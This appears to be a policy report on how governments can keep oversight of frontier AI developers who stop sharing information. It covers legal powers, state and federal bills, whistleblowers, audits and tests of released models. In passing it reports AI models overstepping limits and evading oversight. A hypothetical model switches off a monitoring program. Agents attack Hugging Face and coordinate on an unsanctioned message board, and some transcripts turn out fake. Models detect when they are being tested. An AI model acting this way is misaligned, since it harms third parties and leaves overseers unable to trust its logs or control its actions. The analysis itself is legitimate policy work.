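By the evening of the first day, the new chief executive could have closed outside evaluators' accounts, withdrawn an unreleased model from AISI and removed the safety policy from the website. The change of leadership would be in the news that day, the evaluators and AISI would know within hours that they had lost access, and the public would soon learn that the policy was gone.

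By the end of the quarter, Northlight might have launched a model with only the short report that California requires. AISI and customers could test the version on sale. Departing employees might describe what had changed, as some former OpenAI staff did in 2024. Officials could compare Northlight with other developers, whose cards and test results would still be available. But they would no longer have information about its internal models, and would hear of incidents mainly when an outsider noticed them.

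After a year, the damage would depend on how capable Northlight's models were. If they were behind the frontier, governments could get a rough idea of their dangers from more capable models elsewhere. If they were well ahead of it, no other company's disclosures would show what they could do. Rivals would also have seen what Northlight lost by not disclosing. If Northlight had kept its customers and government contracts, a developer with a high threshold would have less reason to keep sharing.

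The table gives the likely order of events for each instrument in either scenario.

| Instrument | First loss | Delay before outsiders notice | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Early access and versions without safeguards | Hours if the company closes an account, or until the next launch if it delays or narrows access; the public may learn later | Tests of models on sale, with safeguards on |
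| Incident reporting | Near misses and incidents inside the company | Days if a victim notices and can identify the source; otherwise months, or never | Victims' accounts, press reports and the few incidents that the law covers |
| Model cards | Details of internal use and unflattering results | Until the next launch, often weeks or months; possibly never for a test that outsiders did not know about | Old cards, short legally required reports and claims that customers can check |
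| Commitments | Compliance with promises that are still online | Hours or days if the company deletes the text; a year or more if it ignores it | Earlier versions of the promises, as a record of what has changed |

### Partial decline

Both scenarios may be too dramatic. Companies have different motives for sharing information, and they can cut one kind of disclosure while keeping another, so a partial and uneven decline seems more likely than a sudden collapse.

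Events so far support this view. In January 2025 Microsoft's advertising service dropped 57% of its measures under the disinformation code, while Meta's Messenger dropped only 9%. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI in September 2026, that access returned after 17 days, and that the request did not stop companies from publishing model cards. The Straits Times reports that two days before access reportedly returned, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents. The government was asking for more incident reports when testing had become less dependable.

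A partial decline can do more harm than its size suggests, because companies choose what to cut. Under the disinformation code, they reduced measures supporting fact-checkers by 64% and those supporting researchers by 52%, but measures for monitoring the code by only 19%. Every platform dropped its commitment to help create and fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data. These cuts removed much of what would have let outsiders check the companies' claims. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) criticizes some platforms for abandoning commitments while still presenting themselves as signatories.

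The same could happen with AI. Suppose each of the four instruments has an independent 50% chance of revealing a given danger, so that together they reveal it 94% of the time. If each becomes 30% less effective, its chance falls to 35%, and together they still reveal the danger 82% of the time. But if developers remove one subject from all four, such as their internal use of models, the instruments will reveal none of the dangers in that area. They will still reveal 94% of the others, and an official who counted test reports and model cards might see no decline.

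## Legal duties that remain when goodwill ends

A developer that no longer wants to share information still has to obey the law. How much a government then learns depends on how much the law relies on the company's cooperation.

### Five legal powers

Frontier AI laws draw on five powers. The table lists them from most to least reliant on the developer.

| Legal power | What the developer still controls |
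|---|---|
| A duty to publish | What the document says and how much detail it gives |
| A duty to file with a regulator | The same, with fewer readers to notice an omission |
| A power to demand documents | Which records exist and how fully it answers |
| A power to test or inspect | Which models officials know about, and how much technical help they get |
| A power to stop a release | Little about the decision, but much of the evidence behind it |

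A regulator that can ban a model but can't test it has to rely on what the developer says about it, or wait for an accident. The power to stop a release is therefore much more useful if the regulator can also demand documents and run tests.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer reduce a serious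 risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company risks that fine if it breaks the underlying rules, ignores a demand for documents, gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.

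Suppose Northlight, the hypothetical developer, has stopped working with AISI under its new chief executive and writes in a model card that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network. British testers can do nothing about that claim before the launch. The Commission could ask for the test logs and, if the logs left doubts, test the model. It might still have to argue about which version it was entitled to test, because Article 92 does not mention copies with their safeguards switched off.

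The Act also doesn't require anyone to approve a general-purpose model before it goes on sale, so the Commission can usually act only once customers have it. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so these duties probably would not have applied to it at launch. They probably would not apply to many models that a company uses only for its own research either.

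The Commission gained these enforcement powers under the Act on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on sale in August 2025 comply. The Commission took about two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. If it had opened an AI case on the day it gained these powers and worked at the same speed, it would finish in August 2028, when the model would be long out of date. Demands for documents can produce results much sooner, if the company answers them.

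### Refusing to sign the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act does not penalize companies for refusing to sign the Code of Practice. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that refuses to cooperate voluntarily still has most of the important duties under the EU AI Act. It must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If its model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, it must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

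A company that doesn't sign the Code mostly loses convenience, because it has to show by some other means that its measures are adequate. In its guidance, the Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so a non-signatory gives up a possible reduction.

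Signing can therefore suit a reluctant developer as well as a willing one. If Northlight wanted to tell the AI Office as little as possible, it might attract fewer questions by signing the Code and filing reports with little detail than by openly refusing to sign. A signature is weak evidence of goodwill, so the Commission would need to read signatories' reports as closely as it questions developers that refuse to sign.

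### The state laws

The three American state laws rely mainly on duties to publish and to file. California's SB 53 is the only one in force.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers | All five | Publish and file | Publish and file, with further rules possible | Publish, file and hire an outside auditor |
| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office that receives the filings | Attorney general |
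| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

SB 53 gives officials no routine power to demand the test data behind a company's filing. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, including for the unredacted documents that companies must keep for five years. But the attorney general first needs a reason to investigate, and carefully written filings are unlikely to provide one.

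Illinois went further by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year will have to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Because the audit assesses compliance, an auditor could truthfully report that Northlight had fully followed a weak safety framework.

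According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Both laws now only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. The Illinois bill faced less opposition. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the state's House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

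The Illinois law creates no private right of action, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, so victims cannot use it to sue a developer. Similarly, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53. Enforcement in each of these states depends on whether one elected official considers it a priority.

New York and Illinois cannot have enforced their laws yet. California's best-known chance to use SB 53 was the Hugging Face breach, but the state concluded that OpenAI had not been required to report it.

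### Whether the fines are large enough

If Northlight's revenue were $20 billion a year, California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue.

Suppose that disclosing a dangerous test result would delay a launch and cost Northlight $50 million, and that the company estimates a 20% chance of being caught if it hides the result. The fine would have to exceed $250 million for hiding the result to have the higher expected cost. The EU could impose a fine that large, but California would need to prove 250 separate violations to reach $250 million.

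This leaves out other consequences of getting caught. A lawsuit by a state attorney general could frighten customers and investors, lead to private claims under other laws and expose internal emails. The resulting losses could easily exceed the fine, but they too depend on someone finding out. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 80% would cut the necessary fine from $250 million to $62.5 million, so a power to inspect can partly substitute for a bigger penalty.

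### The federal rule that disappeared

A legal duty can also end because the government changes. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and how their models performed in tests for dangerous abilities.

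This obligation was enforceable under the Defense Production Act, and a person who wilfully refuses to provide such information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised it when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order that day. No developer had withdrawn its cooperation, and Congress had not changed the law on which the order rested.

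A state law is harder to remove, because the state legislature must repeal it, a court strike it down or Congress override it. The Trump administration has pursued the last two routes. CSIS describes a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace cumbersome state laws with a light national framework.

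A draft federal bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state laws while adding federal duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because of its sweeping effect on state laws. If Congress passed such a bill and a later administration declined to enforce it, the overridden state duties would no longer be available as a backup.

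### Stopping a model without an AI law

American officials have already used a law written for other purposes to restrict frontier models. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, puts it more strongly, writing that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their models down.

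Officials have also relied on informal pressure. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, and that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 (reproduced in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system under an unpublished framework.

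An export directive can keep a model from some of its users, but it does not require the developer to hand over test results or explain what its engineers do with the model internally. The government therefore still depends on the company for much of what it needs to know before issuing one. Such directives also leave everyone else unsure what the rules are. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, called existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

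### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress for replacing this system with a statute. As of 4 December, none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

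| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power to stop a release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes | Introduced in the House in July and since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, because every advanced model needs approval | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Yes, with emergency orders available almost immediately | Discussion draft |
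| OpenAI's blueprint | A government centre, once it has the capacity | No | A company's proposal |

The FRONTIER Act began as a joint effort by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the July bill as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, introduced seven weeks after the draft appeared. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

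The July version would have closed one of the gaps in SB 53. It counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A new under secretary would receive the reports and license the testing organisations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

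Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. Under a reporting law, officials may never learn that a company has left something out, but under a licensing system officials can delay approval if an applicant submits too little.

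The SAFE AI Act draft depends least on the developer's choices. Government evaluators inside the company would test models before internal use and before release, so Northlight's engineers could not legally spend three months with a model the government had not tested. The government testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

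Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest problem, because most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law. For those provisions to apply before the end of 2028, the draft would have to become law by the end of June 2027. It has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

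OpenAI's 2 June 2026 proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls for compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, annual audits and enforceable penalties. The evaluators could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If they missed a deadline because they lacked staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty. The proposal would also have the federal framework override state laws on the same risks.

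Under the deadline rule, the strength of this duty would depend on the evaluators' budget. Suppose five developers each release a covered model every ten weeks, about the interval between Anthropic's September and November models, so that a new model appears every two weeks on average. A team that needs four weeks per model could test only half of them, and the rest would go on sale with no government test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likewise criticises the requirement for binding only in proportion to the centre's capacity.

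OpenAI's proposed duty on incidents covers only "critical safety incidents involving deployed models". If "deployed" means available to customers, the duty would not have covered the breach of Hugging Face the following month, because the agents responsible were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI also proposed regular outside assessments of internal deployments, so it was not trying to keep them entirely out of the government's view.

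### The argument over compulsion

Supporters of compulsory rules argue that a government should not have to depend on the character of whoever runs an AI company. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* illustrates this with Anthropic's April 2026 decision to restrict its Mythos Preview model. The decision looked responsible, but no regulator could have required it, and another company with the same model might have released it to everyone. A law also binds competitors, which answers the developers' objection that precautions achieve little if only one company takes them.

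#### Candour

Legal duties to disclose could make companies less frank. An engineer who knows that a regulator may read a memo has reason to write it less candidly, and a company that must report every dangerous finding has reason to run fewer tests. Voluntary arrangements sometimes produce more information than a law would, as they did with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach.

A developer that has already stopped cooperating has little candour left to lose, so legal duties will rarely turn a frank company into a cautious one. Legislators can require testing as well as disclosure, so that developers gain nothing by not looking for problems, and can limit how regulators use honest reports of near misses. Trade secrets are the harder problem. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies,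 objected to the June draft's rules on audits and data sharing for this reason.

#### Small companies

Audits, filings and lawyers cost roughly the same for a smaller company as for a larger one. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Large developers might therefore welcome such rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

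Most of these laws deal with the problem by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest duties. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore avoid those duties while training a very dangerous model, because it would stay below a $500 million revenue threshold. The July FRONTIER Act instead tied coverage to spending on AI research and development. Rep. Obernolte's office presented this as a way to spare small innovators, but it would also cover a company that spent billions and earned nothing.

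#### Expertise

A regulator that knows less about the technology than the company does may approve dangerous models, delay safe ones or demand pointless paperwork. Even AISI, which is far better funded than the American centre, needed months to build its hardest cyber test. OpenAI and the sponsors of two of the bills would rely heavily on independent organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this would require a new industry of assessors to examine roughly five frontier laboratories, and that a government team might be quicker and more independent.

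I find no reason in principle why five companies should be too many for one well-funded agency to follow.

#### Misuse by the government

An administration could also use the power to stop a model against a company that has displeased the president. After Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon failed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, The Hill reported. An administration with licensing power could also have delayed Anthropic's next model. Schiff responded to that dispute by preparing limits on the Defense Department's use of AI, but his MONITOR Act would now give the executive branch a say over every advanced model.

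That is a serious objection to a licensing law with vague criteria, but a weaker one to having any law, because the administration has already restricted models through an export directive and private requests. A statute could require published standards, written reasons and a deadline for decisions, and could give developers a right to appeal to a court. They have little of that protection under an unpublished framework.

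### Compulsory in form, voluntary in substance?

Some critics think that existing laws compel developers to do little more than they would have done anyway. Just Security argued in April 2026 that the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks without specifying by how much, so each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It also said that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a release or require particular safeguards. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

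The criticism is mostly right about what companies have to cover, because a developer in California writes its own safety framework, sets its own danger thresholds and decides what goes into its quarterly summary. But the criticism is wrong about whether companies have to take part, since a company that files nothing breaks the law. The law also forbids materially false statements, though officials have no regular way to find them.

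Critics overlook that SB 53 allows a large developer to be fined for failing to follow its own published framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under a purely voluntary policy, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation. Under SB 53, a court could in principle decide what the wording meant, although OpenAI chose that wording and could clarify it in its own favour in the next version.

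The European Commission can demand documents, test models and restrict sales whether or not a developer agrees. If it seldom uses these powers, companies will in practice decide how much risk is acceptable, a concern raised in Just Security.

Northlight's new chief executive could lawfully end its work with AISI and delete its voluntary safety policy on the first day. The company would have to keep the framework that California requires online, but it could replace that framework with a much weaker one if it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. If the AI Office then asked for the test results behind the change, Northlight would have to provide them or risk a fine of up to $600 million.

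## Sources of information that do not need the developer's consent

A government that can demand documents from a developer still has to know which ones to ask for. If the developer has stopped cooperating, employees, auditors, outside researchers, suppliers, victims and courts can sometimes help identify them, though some of these sources rely on the developer's help more than they appear to.

### Insiders

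Employees can learn about an internal model within days of its first use. In the Northlight example, an engineer noticed in April that the model had switched off a monitoring program. The engineer could have told California's attorney general that day, more than a month before AISI saw the model.

California's SB 53 gives employees of frontier developers two levels of protection from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, such as a false statement in a published safety report or a failure to report a critical safety incident. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. It is unclear whether an ordinary security engineer, for example, is covered, and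 a court may have to decide.

A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but the danger must meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which sets a high threshold of harm and covers only certain kinds of incident. The Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as excluding, for example, a huge cyberattack that criminals direct a model to carry out, because a human would be giving the orders.

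The law does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models and test safeguards. It also does not protect outside evaluators if a developer punishes them for talking to the state.

The law lets employees take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month and brief the board every quarter. The law does not include reporters, AISI or private evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so an employee can follow it without the concern ever reaching the public. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law.

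A company that retaliates faces a state penalty of up to $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for SB 53's other violations. An employee can also sue for damages under California's existing labour law and recover legal fees, so Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* goes too far in criticising SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies. Its criticism of the narrow definition of a covered employee is fairer, though Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a generous interpretation by the state could make up for some of the law's weaknesses.

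Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would extend protection to contractors as well as employees, cover substantial dangers to public safety without setting a minimum death toll, and also protect employees who report to members of Congress.

#### Confidentiality agreements

SB 53 prohibits any company policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Northlight could not lawfully use a confidentiality agreement to stop its engineer from giving the logs to the attorney general, but it could still enforce the agreement if the engineer gave them to a newspaper.

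Companies can put financial pressure on staff too. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from those terms. But lifting a ban on criticism leaves the duty of confidentiality in force, so a former employee may be free to call a company reckless but not to publish the test result that would prove it.

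In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

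Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but it affects other employees whichever side is right. The three researchers said that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is accurate, because METR is not one of the recipients the law lists.

#### What Coxon and Robinson disclosed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

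Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger's reply was more revealing than Coxon's resignation because Anthropic could have dismissed the assessment as a newcomer's opinion if it had come only from Coxon.

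David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Outsiders rely on these reports, and he was well placed to know what they left out. But his 3 October essay in The Atlantic was mainly about the company's culture, which he called "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. He pointed to a breach at Hugging Face, which was already public. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

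Neither man's warnings, as the press reported them, identified a hidden test result or an unreported incident that a regulator could investigate. They may have known of none, or they may have felt bound by confidentiality. The resignations did draw political attention. The speaker of New York City's council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

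If a new chief executive shut out AISI, more employees might come forward. The company could respond by letting fewer people see its most sensitive work. Automation would have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because fewer people could notice problems when AI agents run the experiments.

### External audits

Auditors could look for problems systematically, whereas whistleblowers report only what they happen to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, protection against theft and how executives make safety decisions. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit can provide.

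| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Skills that are hard to bring out, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to models, samples of training logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | 2026, with investment |
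| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

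Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They assumed large investments soon after January 2026 when they gave dates for the top two levels, and the cost estimates are very uncertain.

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If Northlight were careless but honest, it would have trouble passing an AAL-2 audit, because the auditors would repeat some of its tests and compare its release decisions with its written rules. But they would probably miss a second model that Northlight kept on separate machines and told nobody about. The audits available now therefore still depend partly on the developer's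 goodwill, although they would need to work without it.

AAL-3 auditors would have a better chance of finding the second model because they would account for all of the company's computing power, so a large block of unexplained use would stand out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to trust the company's figures.

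Even a short visit to a developer can reveal a lot. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face breach for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, when people had previously believed it was one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, so an auditor who relies on logs alone could be misled.

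But the investigators were there because OpenAI had invited them. The count of 1,200 agents covers 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). METR wrote that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR's earlier assessment of four developers' internal agents, the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), also needed each company to grant access.

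#### When the developer pays

METR did not charge for the Hugging Face investigation, but most auditors need an income. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings. They recognise that this rule isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access.

Accountants try to limit the problem by capping the share of a firm's fees that comes from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work easily. The six signatories of the White House accord have pledged to hire auditors. If one firm audited all six for equal fees, each would provide almost 17% of the firm's audit income. To get every client below 10%, the firm would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere.

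An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone.

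AI auditors measure more complicated things than smoke, but the same remedy could work for them. A public body could collect fees from developers, assign the auditors and check some of their work. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, and would require another source of payment at AAL-3.

Suppose Northlight hires an auditor, then ends the contract in the third week, when the auditor asks about an unexplained block of computing power. The auditor has learned something important, but its confidentiality agreement may prevent it from telling anyone. Under the proposal, if a company refuses an auditor access without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst in its conclusions. That helps only if the auditor can still publish them.

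American financial law deals with part of this problem. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must say so publicly within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. The former auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would quickly alert the public when a developer cancels an audit. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but they will still be able to change auditors.

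### Tests of released models

Most outside assessments of AI rely on products already on sale. Researchers can start on launch day, publish without the developer's approval and compare one company's model with another's. Safeguards limit what researchers can learn about a model's full abilities, as with AISI's tests of released models.

Developers' terms of service can limit these tests further. They commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering a model, which a safety researcher may need to try. A company seldom has to sue, because it can close the researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, saying their methods broke its rules. In 2024 more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking developers to promise not to punish good-faith testing.

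Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor" that would protect auditors and researchers who follow established practices. A developer could withdraw a safe harbor that existed only in its own policy. A law could stop developers from suing these researchers and auditors or closing their accounts in retaliation, though it would need to exclude people who claim an attack was research only after they are caught.

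In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, independent researchers found the problem without the company's help, but it took pressure from regulators to get an explanation. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. The cars' software detected official laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

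AI testers face a similar problem, though nobody programmed it. Coxon told Mills that it is now "just a daily fact" of working with models that they can detect when they are being tested. A model may therefore behave better for a researcher than for a customer.

### Suppliers' records

Developers can hide a model more easily than the computing power needed to train it. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which SB 53 begins to apply, would take about 29 days. The cloud company that owns the chips would have a month of billing, electricity and network records.

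Officials could use those records to infer that a large run had probably taken place, and roughly when, but not what the model had learned. They might not even be able to establish that it was a training run, because serving millions of customers or running thousands of research agents also keeps chips busy. Records of chip sales are even less precise, since they show only how much computing a company could do.

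Suppliers may not be very independent either. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google trains its own models on chips it designs, in data centres it owns, so it is largely its own supplier. Suppliers also owe their customers confidentiality and would usually want a legal order before disclosing information. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but the rule would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic.

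Researchers can get satellite images and building permits without a developer's consent. Epoch AI, a research group, uses them to estimate the size of large data centres. These estimates can show months in advance that a developer will have much more computing power, but not how the developer plans to use it.

### Customers and victims

Customers notice when a model changes its behaviour, leaks data or damages their files, and a large customer can complain publicly or ask for an explanation before it renews a contract. Victims can act even faster, and they don't need the developer's cooperation. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible for the incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

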